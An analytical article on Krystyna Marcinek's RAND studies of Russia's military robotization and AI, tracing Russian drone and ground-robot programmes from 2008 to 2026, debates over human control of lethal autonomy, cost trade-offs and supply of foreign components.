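# Krystyna Marcinek's RAND analysis of Russian military AI and autonomy

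## Marcinek's studies and the Russian programme they examine

Krystyna Marcinek is a policy researcher at RAND, an American non-profit research institute that works largely on defence and public policy. Marcinek mainly studies Russia, European security and deterrence. A smaller part of this work examines Russia's plan to "robotize" its armed forces by shifting combat, reconnaissance and support tasks from soldiers to unmanned vehicles and weapons. Human operators still control most of these machines by radio. Artificial intelligence matters to the plan because software that can interpret camera images and choose a course of action could eventually do the operator's job, including choosing what to attack.

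The Russian defence ministry began pursuing military robotics in earnest after the 2008 war with Georgia, which Russian troops fought with almost no drones. By the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it had a robotics programme, a commission to run it and a testing centre, and the state's long-term weapons plan included robots. But the ministry had made much less progress in producing robots that could fight.

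### Career and published work

Marcinek previously held analytical and advisory posts in the Polish Prime Minister's Office, Ministry of Internal Affairs and military, mainly concerned with Russian influence on Poland and its region, according to the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Marcinek then became a doctoral fellow at RAND's graduate school and a research associate at Livermore, working there on a mathematical model of whether unmanned weapons make states more willing to use force. By May 2025 Marcinek was an associate policy researcher at RAND and a professor at its graduate school, according to the speakers' biographies for *Russia's Military After Ukraine* (2025), a briefing in SMA's speaker series for the US military. The biography lists emerging technology last among Marcinek's subjects, after the Russian military, subversion,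 information and cyber operations, and the lessons of the war in Ukraine. *Understanding Russian Subversion* (Radin, Demus and Marcinek, 2020), which is typical of the work on those other subjects, drew together past research on how and why Russia undermines other governments.

The main work on robots is *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* (Marcinek and Han, March 2023). Marcinek and Han asked what the Russian military wants from robotics and AI, how much autonomy it would give machines, and whether it means to replace soldiers or only help them. They also asked whether Moscow had delivered on its plans, or could. The title refers to an idea in Russian military writing that cheap robots might make a richer rival's advanced weapons uneconomical.

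Their evidence is mostly text. The analysis site Re: Russia, in its review *The Fight Against the Human Factor* (2023), describes the report's sources as Russian scientific articles and official documents on robotics and technological development, and adds that the RAND analysts began work before the 2022 invasion. The blogger Elhefnawy (2023), in *The Russian Armed Forces' Robotization Aspirations*, summarizes the 132-page report. It covers what Russian military thinkers mean by robotization, what the state has planned and done, and what the country's industry and science could support. Elhefnawy also notes how much effort went into explaining Russian terms that even a reader of Russian might misunderstand.

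Sources of this kind are good evidence of what officers and officials hope for and how they talk about it. They are weaker evidence of what works, since a ministry has good reason to make its published plans look achievable. But according to Re: Russia, the report also draws on Russian researchers who complain that the robots break down often and cost too much for mass use. The report's timing is a harder problem, because Marcinek and Han published it a year into a war that would change how both sides used drones. Their summary described the war's outcome as "yet to be determined", and much of what they had read was older than the war.

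Marcinek's doctoral dissertation, *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), uses quite different methods. Its main part is a game-theoretic model, a mathematical description of a contest in which each side bases its choices on what it expects the other to do. In the model, two major powers confront each other over a third country, and Marcinek examines how autonomous weapons would change their choices. A second part studies whether the use of robots would affect the Russian public's support for a hypothetical military intervention. Three members of the RAND school's faculty supervised and approved the work. Marcinek submitted it in August 2023, but RAND did not publish it until 9 July 2026, so the publication date does not mean that it covers the later years of the war.

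Marcinek and eight colleagues also wrote *Russia's Military After Ukraine* (Grisé, Cozad and colleagues, 2024), a study of how Russia may rebuild its army. They considered past Russian reforms, the army's performance in Ukraine, and political, economic, demographic and technical pressures. According to the defence news site 19FortyFive, they drew on official statements, the writings of military academics, and discussions with experts and government advisers in Poland, Estonia, Lithuania and Sweden. The names after the first author's are in alphabetical order, so Marcinek's position does not indicate what she contributed. Marcinek has also spoken publicly on the subject, including at a conference that RAND (2024) held in Washington with the Polish Institute of International Affairs.

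Marcinek's work on military robots consists of a sole-authored dissertation, a report written with a co-author, and a contribution to a much broader study.

### Who steers, and who decides to fire

Any judgement of how far Russia has robotized its forces depends on what counts as a robot, and official Russian documents use the term loosely. Re: Russia reports that they use "robotic systems", "automated control systems" and "artificial intelligence" even where the ministry has merely automated a task that someone used to do by hand. This is one reason RAND's analysts thought an official target of making 30 percent of weapons robotic by 2025 could be met only on paper.

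A unit might send a small drone with a camera and a warhead to find a howitzer behind the enemy's front line. If the drone is remotely controlled, a pilot watches the video, steers it the whole way and dives it onto the gun. Nobody is aboard, but the pilot makes every choice, and the attack will probably fail if the enemy jams the radio link.

Automation controls parts of a drone's flight with fixed rules. The drone holds its height, follows a list of points on a map and returns home if it loses its signal. It does this the same way every time, even when circumstances make it unwise. Autonomy begins when the software has to interpret its surroundings and choose among actions that nobody specified in advance. For example, it has to distinguish a gun barrel under netting from a felled tree, then work out an approach. The border between automation and autonomy is blurred, and a single drone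 can take off automatically, search autonomously and switch to a pilot's control for the final dive.

The drone's flying ability is separate from the question of who decides that it should strike. Military writers describe a person's part in that decision by their place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the drone reports the howitzer and circles until an operator approves the attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a supervising operator calls it off, perhaps within a few seconds. With the human out of the loop, the operator launches the drone with a description of the target and has no further say, and the drone strikes whatever its software identifies as a match. An autonomous weapon system is one that can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. This definition covers the second and third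 arrangements, even though the second has a supervisor, but not the first.

So a drone could fly fifty kilometres by itself and still leave the decision to fire to a person. Russian projects before the war often aimed at roughly that combination. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology at the American research organisation CNA, told Breaking Defense (2021) that ministry statements pointed to "a human firmly in the loop to make the final strike decision". In the same interview, he described several projects meant to produce a robot that navigates to its target, as well as official discussions in which full autonomy seemed almost inevitable.

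### From Georgia to the AI department, 2008–2022

The Soviet Union tried to build military drones before its collapse. According to Ridl, a site for analysis of Russian affairs, Israel's defeat of Syrian forces in Lebanon in 1982, with precision weapons and new information systems, shocked the Kremlin. The Soviet Union responded at the very end of the decade with the Pchela, a reconnaissance drone that could make at most five two-hour flights. Ridl blames this poor result on a lack of money, specialists and technology, but above all on how the military organised its research and manufacturing.

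Russia went to war with Georgia in August 2008 with one Pchela drone system against 40 Israeli-made Hermes 450 and Skylark drones, by Re: Russia's count. General Vladimir Shamanov, who deployed paratroopers in Abkhazia for the invasion, later recalled a Georgian Hermes 450 that hovered constantly over the force. According to *Russia Seizes Opportunity to Expand Drone Usage*, the troops could not shoot it down because their heat-seeking Igla missiles did not register it as a target. Russia won the war in five days, but its generals were alarmed that a far smaller army could watch their movements from the air and they could not do the same.

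The ministry first tried to buy drones from Russian developers. Re: Russia dates the start of the ministry's robotization concepts to 2008 and says that it invested 5 billion rubles in Russian drones, which then fell short of its standards. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that the developer Vega was the main recipient of a sum of this size, which it converted to $158.5 million. It also complained of six years of failure to build a decent drone, which would put the start of the effort at about 2005. If so, the programme was already in trouble when the Georgian war exposed its problems, and the shortage of drones was not simply due to a lack of attention or money.

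In 2009 the ministry turned to Israel. It first spent $50 million on two types of drone from Israel Aerospace Industries, the BirdEye 400 and an improved Searcher 2, Flight International reported. A further deal brought more advanced systems and, for the first time, some of the technology behind them. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Drones Are Not Toys* dates an agreement between the Israeli firm and the Russian company Oboronprom to 2010. How much Russia learned from the purchases is uncertain. Israeli sources told Flight International that the deals covered only basic technology for small systems, while others said they had given Russian industry a "big leap" towards an armed drone. Russian models began to appear, and by 2010 the border service and the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had the Zala 421-05, the Irkut-10 and the Orlan.

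For several more years, firms designed robots with little coordination. The state then built up institutions, which Bendett (2017) describes in *Red Robots Rising*. The Advanced Research Foundation, which Bendett calls the Foundation for Advanced Studies, dates from 2012. It is Russia's counterpart to DARPA, the Pentagon agency for ambitious early-stage research, and its robotics projects included an unmanned ground vehicle for special forces. In 2014 the defence ministry approved a programme called "Creation of Prospective Military Robotics through 2025" and formed a robotics development commission under the minister, Sergei Shoigu. The programme covered air, ground, surface and underwater robots, as Bendett explained at an event recorded in CNAS's *Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020).

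A research and testing centre dates from the same period, according to Re: Russia, which cites Pavel Dulnev, a professor at Russia's Academy of Military Sciences. The ministry, the arms industry and universities met at an annual conference to discuss what the forces would need over the next 10 to 20 years and to agree on common standards. Bendett dated the first conference to 2016 in the essay and to 2017 at the later event.

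Much of the English-language information on this history comes from Bendett, as author, speaker or interviewee, so agreement among sources that rely on him is not independent confirmation. However, Dulnev's account, which comes from the Russian side, supports the main points, namely the commission and the programme to 2025.

From 2015 the Russian military used the war in Syria to try out tactics and ways of operating, according to AFPC's *The Rise of Russia's Hi-Tech Military*. In 2017 President Vladimir Putin said that autonomous robotic systems could fundamentally change how the armed forces operate. Bendett writes that Russia flew unmanned aircraft in Syria more often than piloted ones. Most were small and cheap, and the main model was the Orlan-10, which has a range of up to 120 kilometres. In eastern Ukraine, Russian drones found targets for artillery. On the ground in Syria, Russian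 engineers cleared mines with the Uran-6, a version of a Croatian robot. Bendett judges that reports of Syrian troops using armed Russian ground robots were probably false.

Chatham House (2021), the British foreign-policy institute, described the general approach as gradually adding new technologies to established weapons. Russia also had newer kinds of weapon. According to Chatham House's chapter on robotics, the state arms company Rostec announced in February 2021 that it had tested two "kamikaze" drones in Syria, the Kub and the Lancet, which fly into their targets and explode. Even so, Russia's first armed drone did not enter service until late 2020, twelve years after the Georgian war, according to the summary of Marcinek and Han's report.

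The ministry funds large weapons purchases through the state armament programme, a long-term plan. The previous plan set aside very little for robotics. Re: Russia reports that the government made drones, combat robots and AI a priority in the 2018–2027 plan. As Russian troops massed around Ukraine, analysts at CNA (2022) expected an invading force to bring a growing set of autonomous capabilities for reconnaissance, fire and command.

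In September 2022, seven months into the war, CNA's Russia specialists reported that reconnaissance drones had helped Russian forces find and hit targets with some effect but had suffered heavy losses. Long-range combat drones were scarce, mine-clearing robots appeared in a few places, and combat ground robots were absent. Soldiers relied widely on the DJI Mavic, a commercial quadcopter. The analysts found no evidence in open sources that Russia was using AI in its operations, but they cautioned that AI leaves few visible traces.

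In August 2022, during the war, the defence ministry announced a department for the use of AI in weapons development. The department was to consolidate research then spread across the ministry's own departments, research institutes and arms companies, and CNA expected existing military AI projects to report to it. Shoigu's commission had first met the same problem of scattered work in robotics eight years earlier, and Bendett had warned in 2017 that too many government bodies with overlapping duties might get in one another's way.

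## What Russia wants from military robots and how much it would let them decide

The ministry kept returning to robots despite poor results, partly because it could not hope to outspend the United States. The "asymmetric response" in the title of Marcinek and Han's report means making a rival's costly weapons uneconomical instead of matching them, an idea they trace to earlier Russian strategists. They write that in the years before the report, Russian thinkers seemed increasingly to agree that robots and AI could be that response.

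### The case for cheap robots

The argument is that Russia cannot afford to match American weapons but can build cheap, capable robots, that stopping these robots costs the enemy more than sending them costs Russia, and that they spare soldiers, whom Russia has trouble replacing. The last claim could justify the plan by itself, since an army short of people might accept a robot that costs more than whatever it destroys.

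The claim about money is the easiest to accept. Nadibaidze (2022), writing for an American think tank, noted in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* that Russian defence spending had fallen since 2015–2016 and was below that of the United States or China. For that reason, some Russian commentators wanted to concentrate on a few key technologies. Chatham House also found that the General Staff had repeatedly shown interest in asymmetric responses to high-tech adversaries. The war has since strained the economy further, and a specialist who spoke to 19FortyFive thought Russia would not be able to afford a modern, high-quality force.

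It is much less certain that Russia can build robots that are both cheap and capable. Elhefnawy read the plan as a hope that "wonder weapons" would rescue Russia from a worsening security position. Russia has a much smaller industrial base than many other major states and imports parts even for simple drones, so Elhefnawy doubted that it could overtake the rest of the world in AI weapons. That objection is hard to answer for the planned unmanned tanks that fight by themselves, but it is weaker for cheap flying drones, which do not require a technological lead.

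The Geran, a Russian version of the Iranian Shahed-136 long-range drone, which explodes on its target, shows why. *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine's Drone War*, which Peterson wrote for the US Irregular Warfare Center, cites a Ukrainian intelligence official's estimate that Russia could make about 5,000 a month. On the night of 23 March 2026, Russia launched 948 one-way attack drones, more than in the whole first half of 2023. It reached this scale by adapting a foreign design, without any breakthrough in AI.

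Whether such drones cost the enemy more than they cost Russia depends on the price of each drone and the price of the weapon used to stop it. The table illustrates this with invented round figures. In it, Russia sends 100 drones, and the defender stops each one with a single missile or a single interceptor, a small drone that hunts other drones.

| Illustration: 100 drones, all stopped | Defender uses $400,000 missiles | Defender uses $5,000 interceptors |
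|---|---|---|
| Russia sends $30,000 drones | Russia spends $3 million, the defender $40 million | Russia spends $3 million, the defender $0.5 million |
| Russia sends $300,000 drones | Russia spends $30 million, the defender $40 million | Russia spends $30 million, the defender $0.5 million |

A defender that fires missiles at cheap drones spends 13 times as much as Russia, but if Russia uses expensive drones and the defender uses cheap interceptors, Russia spends 60 times as much. The interceptor's price accounts for most of the difference. Switching to cheap interceptors would reverse the advantage even if the drones stayed cheap, while the defender would still spend more if only the drone's price rose tenfold. The defender could use five cheap interceptors on every $30,000 drone and still spend less than Russia, so the interceptors can miss fairly often.

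These sums leave out the damage a drone does if it gets through. A defender may be right to keep firing $400,000 missiles at $30,000 drones to protect targets such as power stations. Running out of missiles is a greater danger than the expense, and Peterson reports that Russia sends Gerans partly to use up Ukraine's air-defence missiles before a missile attack.

By April 2026 Ukraine was making about 70 percent of its Geran kills with cheaper interceptors, which cost about $1,000 to $3,000 each, according to Ukrainian military figures that Peterson cites. Russia has responded with faster, jet-powered drones. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said that Russia planned to double their share of its drone strikes to 50 percent, as Struck-Feshchenko reported in *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%* (2026). These drones presumably cost more to build, but if cheap interceptors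 cannot catch them, Ukraine will have to fall back on missiles. The cost advantage can therefore shift whenever either army adapts. It also doesn't automatically go to the poorer side, because a rich country can buy cheap drones too.

### Substitution, augmentation and the motives behind them

Marcinek and Han conclude that the Russian military wants unmanned systems to substitute for soldiers rather than augment what they can do. An unmanned tank that attacks a trench in place of a crewed one is a substitute, while a small robot that scouts the trench for an infantry squad augments the squad. Re: Russia presents this as the key difference RAND found between the Russian and American approaches.

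Other evidence supports the contrast, at least for ground forces. AFPC says Russia emphasizes armed robots, including the tank-sized Uran-9, while American ground robots largely scout and support troops. In 2020 Vitaly Davydov, deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, said that "living fighters will gradually begin to be replaced by their robotic 'brothers'" (Atherton, *Robots Will Replace Soldiers In Combat, Says Russia*, 2020).

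But the defence ministry has also said that AI should give people more information and help them decide faster, rather than replace them, according to Bendett (2023), in *Russian military debates AI development and use*. CommBox's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* likewise describes AI in Russian command systems as mainly supporting human decisions. The ministry's two positions are compatible if robots replace soldiers under fire while software assists their commanders. On that reading, RAND's contrast applies to front-line tasks and much less to headquarters.

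Demography is probably Russia's most durable reason for replacing soldiers with machines. Elhefnawy compares Russia's 150 million people with NATO's roughly 900 million. Russia also has a very long border, and Nadibaidze found that its planners wanted cameras, sensors and drones to reduce the number of people guarding it. Marcinek and Han also cite the low morale and poor performance of Russian troops in Ukraine. The account of their report in Re: Russia adds the political damage from heavy casualties in foreign wars.

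After nearly five years of war, that last motive looks weaker. The Kyiv Independent describes a tacit bargain in which Russians believe volunteers went to war for money, and few mourn them. In her dissertation, *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, Marcinek found that robots had no significant effect on Russian public support for a hypothetical intervention.

Drones have not kept Russian losses low either, because Ukraine has them too. Ukraine's drone forces claimed to have struck more than 50,000 Russian soldiers in autumn 2026, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). This is one side's claim about its enemy, and we can't tell from it how many more soldiers Russia would have lost without its own drones.

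Nadibaidze describes another motive, national status. Russian leaders treat advanced technology as a mark of a great power, and in 2021 Russia put a humanoid robot and the Marker, an unmanned ground vehicle, on its postage stamps. Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, called combat robots a symbol of the armed forces' renaissance and a promising export. A ministry that buys robots for prestige is likely to favour impressive prototypes over the large numbers of cheap, simple machines that the asymmetric response needs.

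### Letting the machine decide

Replacing soldiers with robots creates pressure to let the machines make decisions, because a remotely controlled robot still needs an operator. Marcinek and Han conclude only that Russian leaders "might endorse fully autonomous systems" if these became technologically feasible, a choice Russia had not yet faced when they wrote.

Nadibaidze found that Russian officials contradicted one another. At United Nations talks, Russian diplomats opposed any ban or new rules on autonomous weapons, accepted the need for human control, and described such weapons as a technology of the future. But in 2021, Shoigu announced that Russia had begun producing combat robots that could fight autonomously.

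The ministry's working definition of an autonomous weapon adds to the confusion. It covers unmanned equipment that performs military tasks under remote control, autonomously or through a mixture of the two, but excludes munitions. A robot steered entirely by a person would therefore count as autonomous, while a drone that chooses a target and blows itself up on it might not, because it could be classed as a munition.

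Several of the Russians Nadibaidze quotes were wary of giving machines too much authority. Putin said in 2020 that AI could not be president because it had no heart, soul or conscience. Sergei Abramov, an industrial director at Rostec, said operators must be completely sure of the target before switching a weapon to full autonomy. Developers were nevertheless testing more independent machines. In one experiment, a drone found a target and sent the coordinates to a ground vehicle, which would then decide whether to attack while an operator watched through cameras.

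Nadibaidze thinks these contradictions suggest that Russia's political, diplomatic and military communities were still debating the question. Bendett, writing a year later, describes a clearer official position. The ministry still wanted a human in the loop, and in March 2023 it released a document affirming human control over many military uses of AI. But some Russian experts expected machines to take over combat decisions eventually, and Bendett doubted whether a person could keep making the right final decision as warfare speeds up.

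Russian officers want to keep a person in charge largely because they think today's machines are not good enough, so better machines could change their minds. Bendett told Breaking Defense in 2021 that people across the ministry opposed full autonomy because a robot could not reproduce a soldier's experience of making decisions. Some military researchers also argue that a neural network cannot go beyond the examples used to train it, so it would miss the inventive or risky move that a human commander might try.

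That partly supports Marcinek and Han's prediction. But some of the same researchers think a lifetime's experience can never fit into a computer program, and better software would not address Putin's remark about the soul. Marcinek and Han therefore seem about right to qualify their prediction with "might."

In Re: Russia's account of the report, reducing civilian casualties is an explicit goal of American research on military robots but not of Russian research. This does not prove that Russia is indifferent to harm to civilians. Nadibaidze reports that Russian officials make humanitarian arguments for autonomy, talking of protecting human lives and easing the moral and psychological burden on soldiers. Russia has also argued at the UN that future autonomous weapons could avoid some human mistakes if their developers supplied adequate data.

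Such data may be hard to collect on a test range, because software that has to distinguish fighters from civilians needs trials in realistic conditions. On a real battlefield, its mistakes can kill people. Marcinek and Han found that Russia already uses its combat deployments to test new systems. According to Re: Russia's account, wanting to test this software could even give Russia an incentive to enter conflicts solely for that purpose. But in the known cases, Syria and Ukraine, Russia tested weapons in wars it was fighting for other reasons.

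### Robots in a mass army

If Russia really means to replace soldiers, its plans for rebuilding the army ought to reflect that. Grisé and colleagues, including Marcinek, developed four possible pathways for the army after the war:

- **The Shoigu Plan** follows proposals that Shoigu made as defence minister.
- **Revisiting Old Models** returns to mass, with heavy reliance on conscription, mobilization, nuclear weapons and domestic production.
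- **A New, New Look** rebuilds a smaller but better force.
- **A New Operational Model** requires major institutional reforms.

Using robots in place of soldiers fits most naturally into the pathway called A New, New Look. Samus (2025) writes in *Russia's potential strategy in case of "frozen" conflict* that this pathway would prioritize asymmetric capabilities and advanced automated command systems. But RAND's team considered it less likely, according to Samus, because Russia has long relied on numbers. The team also expected the loss of technical specialists and limits on imported microchips to hold back improvements in quality.

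The Center for European Policy Analysis reports that RAND considered the Soviet-style mass army the most likely choice. It quotes the study as saying that Russia had already fallen back on "older systems, overwhelming firepower, and mass" in Ukraine. In October 2025, the Institute for the Study of War instead forecast that until 2030 Russia would combine its pre-war structure, wartime adaptations and hopes for precision strikes.

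A September 2026 decree increased the Russian military's total staff by about 15,500, the fourth increase that year, according to *Putin signs latest decree increasing Russian military staff* (Farrell, 2026). CNA found in August 2025 that most of the Russian military elite believed the war had confirmed their earlier military thinking, despite the widespread use of unmanned systems.

Russia is also enlarging its drone force. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) described its expanding structure in November. Peterson cites a post in which Syrskyi, a Ukrainian commander, said Russia planned to have 165,000 people in the force by the end of 2026. That would be nearly a quarter the size of Russia's offensive force in Ukraine, which Syrskyi put at 721,300 in June, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

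A drone force of 165,000 people may replace soldiers in some tasks, but the army still has to find and train pilots as long as people fly the drones by hand. So far Russia has added robots to a mass army without making the army smaller. The most striking claim that robots have replaced soldiers in this war comes from Ukraine, whose president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said in April 2026 that aerial and ground drones had captured a Russian position without any soldiers.

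## Whether Russia can build them: innovation, sanctions and the record to 2026

Russian planners originally wanted much more than a drone force attached to a mass army. But they could meet their target of making 30 percent of weapons robotic by 2025 only by counting ordinary automation. If a factory adds an automatic aiming system to an old gun and the ministry lists it as a robot, the robotic share rises even though the gun still has its crew. Counting this loosely also makes it almost impossible to tell how close Russia came to the target.

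The robots Russia had built were unreliable and expensive, and most imitated Western designs, Re: Russia reports. The Uran-9 did especially badly in its trials in Syria. In built-up areas, its operators could control it from no more than 300 to 500 metres away, and the link sometimes dropped for over an hour, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026). Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing combat ground robot fleet* adds that its cannon could not fire on the move. The Russians concluded that such machines would be unfit for combat for another 10 to 15 years.

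### What an innovation system needs

Marcinek and Han argued that Russia's long-term prospects depended on its innovation system, meaning the firms, universities, defence industry, armed forces and rules that together turn research into weapons. Such a system needs inputs such as skilled people, components and research, close links between those who invent, build and use weapons, and institutions that reward them for working together. Marcinek and Han expected the 2022 sanctions to damage the inputs and thought the links and institutions would probably remain weak.

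Russia trains many engineers but struggles to keep them. According to Re: Russia's account of the study, 14,000 scientists left the country in 2012, and the number had risen to 70,000 by 2021. The later figure probably includes other skilled specialists, since losing 70,000 scientists a year would soon empty the country's laboratories, so the trend is more credible than the exact numbers. More than five million Russians have moved abroad since 1991, according to *Lessons from Russia's Dysfunctional Pre-War Innovation Economy*, a study from the American think tank CSIS. It cites the historian Stephen Kotkin's view that political repression drove out many of the educated. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, also published by CSIS, writes that the invasion accelerated the loss of technical talent.

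In Russia's favor, over a third of its students graduate in science, engineering and mathematics, against 18 percent in the United States. These figures somewhat overstate Russia's advantage. The United States has more than twice as many people, so its lower share can still produce as many engineers, and Re: Russia notes that Russian teaching in these subjects lags behind the West's. The Russian government wants universities to graduate 15,500 AI specialists a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022.

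Re: Russia also reports that up to 80 percent of the components in Russian robots were imported. Wreckage from Ukraine suggests that the share may be even higher for drones. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that documents weapons in war zones, examined parts from Russian missiles and drones between February 2022 and April 2025. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes 2025) reports that 68 percent of the sampled drone parts were foreign and 7 percent Russian, which means nine in ten of the parts whose origin investigators could establish were foreign. In 20 drones of the Shahed type, all but 15 of more than 1,400 identifiable parts carried foreign brands.

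Russia also contributed little to the world's robotics research, and most of what it did contribute came from joint projects with Western universities, which ended after the invasion. But Russian developers have found that they can do a good deal without original research. Bondar describes how they take Western and Chinese companies' open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and modify, and build military tools on top of them. Marcinek and Han had expected Russia to try to get the software it needed through cyber theft and industrial espionage, but much of it turned out to be freely available.

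The links between inventors and the army have improved most. RAND's analysts saw too little contact between universities and the private firms making the main advances in AI. During the war, volunteers gave inventors another route to the army. Civilian engineers built the first Molniya, a strike drone made largely of foam and plywood, in garage workshops. When it worked at the front, the government paid to expand production, which a company called Sudoplatov took over. Another volunteer group, Project Archangel, grew into a network of drone schools in about 20 Russian cities, whose engineers develop equipment alongside the people learning to use it. In August 2024 the defence ministry set up Rubicon, a combat unit and training centre partly modelled on such groups, and absorbed some experienced volunteer units into it.

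The forecast of weak innovation networks therefore looks too pessimistic, at least for small drones, but the forecast of weak institutions has held up better. Bondar's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, an earlier study in the same CSIS series, describes state research institutes that still use paper questionnaires to gather requirements for military software, often without complete data from its intended users. The ministry has found ways to bypass these institutes but has done little to reform them.

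Despite the weaknesses they listed, Marcinek and Han thought Russia might still develop pockets of excellence, narrow fields where it does well despite a weak wider technology base. Re: Russia gives several of their reasons. Russia has a long tradition of scientific education, still contributes to semiconductor research, and learned in Soviet times how to steal designs and smuggle equipment. Visa restrictions and economic trouble might also keep more of its young specialists at home. A narrow field needs only a few good engineers and a modest supply of chips, so Russia could succeed in one while falling further behind overall. By 2026 the best candidate was computer vision for cheap drones.

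### How far drones can act alone

Russia's most ambitious plans for autonomy have produced the least. Since 2021, Kronshtadt, which makes the large Orion drone, had promoted swarms in which an operator would choose the targets and software would divide the work among the drones. Bondar found no sign that Russia had used such a swarm in combat, and Ukrainians who examined downed Orions found little of the computing equipment that onboard AI normally needs. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

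ZALA, which makes the Lancet, has been more successful with software that it also sells to civilian customers. A Lancet operator told an interviewer that he could switch on an aid called "Ira" for the final approach, and that the software then "takes over and does the job". Bondar connects it with IRRA, a ZALA program that helps civilian drones inspect energy facilities and find fires. It is uncertain how much the software does in a strike. ZALA publicized a Lancet's strike on a Ukrainian sea drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the video thought a person had probably steered the Lancet all the way.

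The Molniya uses a much simpler technique. Its operator chooses a target and locks on to it, and the onboard computer then tracks whatever moves and stands out from the background. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone continues the attack. It cannot tell a tank from a tractor, but it doesn't need to because the operator has already chosen the target. The basic version initially cost about $300, and one with better cameras and a satellite link costs about $5,000, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets. The Molniya comes close to the cheap but capable robot that Russian strategists had hoped for.

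An operator picks the target for both the Lancet and the Molniya, so neither is an autonomous weapon system in the sense used here, but the V2U may be. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, but those recovered in October and November had no communication equipment, so nobody could have steered them after launch. They carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small American computer designed for AI, and reportedly ran a neural network trained to recognise objects in camera images. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties.

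That conclusion is plausible, but some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator could have directed that attack. Bondar also suggests that the drones recognise one another by marks painted on their wings, but infers this from their behaviour. The lack of modems in later drones is much stronger evidence. If those drones do choose their own targets, Russia's military has already used a crudely built drone to take the step that Marcinek and Han said its leaders "might endorse".

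### Ground robots and command software

Ground robots have reached serial production but remain far behind. StateWatch, a Ukrainian think tank, identified 32 Russian models in April 2026 and found evidence that at least 20 types had been in combat against Ukraine. Production had shifted from state arms plants to private companies and public-private partnerships. The most common robot is probably the Kurier, a tracked vehicle that can carry up to 200 kilograms. Volunteers from Ulan-Ude in Siberia designed it and later handed production to a company near Moscow. Fiorenza's *Russia shows more applications of Kuryer UGV* describes videos from spring 2026 of the Kurier towing a trailer, carrying an automatic mortar and firing a North Korean rocket launcher.

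Russia seems to have missed its 2025 production goal for ground robots by a wide margin. Defence minister Andrei Belousov said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received several hundred of them in 2024 and would get about ten times as many in 2025. A year later StateWatch still put output at hundreds a year, according to Defence Blog, and the robots handled only about 0.2 percent of Russian military logistics.

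None of these robots makes important decisions on its own. StateWatch's analysts wrote that every ground robot then at the front was under remote control, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia uses at least 20 types of ground robotic systems in war* (2026). The robots therefore need a good signal. Many had used Starlink, the American satellite internet service, until most Russian units lost access in February 2026. Operators went back to radio, which hills and jamming can block, and to fibre-optic cables, which can break. In a few cases a soldier climbed aboard and drove the robot. Internal Russian documents obtained by Ukrainska Pravda also describe overheating, failed batteries and trouble in the rain. One gives an average distance of 3 kilometres a week, which suggests that the robots mostly work behind the front.

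Oryx, a website that counts losses visible in photographs and videos, had recorded 69 destroyed Russian ground robots and 247 Ukrainian ones by May 2026. Losses only roughly indicate how much each side uses the robots, because those kept in the rear survive longer, but Ukraine's figure of 22,000 ground-robot missions in three months also suggests heavy Ukrainian use. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) considers the technology at an early stage in Russia and elsewhere. Ukraine nevertheless uses it far more, so immature technology cannot fully explain Russia's slow progress.

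Russia has done better with software that helps people aim. For two decades the defence ministry pursued a single automated system to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons throughout the armed forces. Bondar, in the earlier CSIS study, describes a wartime shift towards smaller programs that each do a particular job. One of these, Glaz/Groza, connects drone pilots with artillery:

1. The pilot places a crosshair on a target, and the software works out its coordinates.
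2. A second soldier receives them on a tablet, which calculates how to aim the gun.
3. After the first shell lands, the pilot marks the point of impact and the software corrects the aim.

The process takes a few minutes, whereas soldiers working with maps and voice reports could need hours. People still choose the target and order the shot.

Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's unmanned forces, says drones now carry out up to 80 percent of all fire missions. He has an obvious interest in giving a high number, and "up to" may describe an exceptional day or sector. Most of those drones have human pilots, so even an accurate figure would show how heavily Russia relies on unmanned weapons but reveal very little about autonomy. Russian military scholars admitted in early 2025 that their forces were 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones.

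The army's progress in AI is uneven too. On a nine-point scale of technical readiness, Russian specialists rate image and sound analysis at 6 to 9 but written-language processing at only 1 to 3. In 2025 the ministry began collecting drone footage and strike results in a central database, partly to train better recognition software. Russia's own combat operations supply this data, an advantage that sanctions cannot remove.

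### American chips and Chinese suppliers

Studies of Russian weapons appear to differ on whether Russia depends mainly on the United States or on China. Bondar started with a Ukrainian military intelligence database of more than 5,350 components and selected 705 drone components that could support onboard AI. These were 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies headquartered in the United States made 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory units and 38 percent of the sensors. China's share of all 705 was below 9 percent.

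Conflict Armament Research counted a much wider range of parts and included missiles, so it found a lower American share. KSE Institute's *Russia* (2023) gives a higher share, partly because it excludes Russian parts. Defence Blog's figure for China describes where Russia gets its electronics, regardless of who designed them.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bondar | AI-related drone parts, by the maker's headquarters | More than 50% American, under 9% Chinese |
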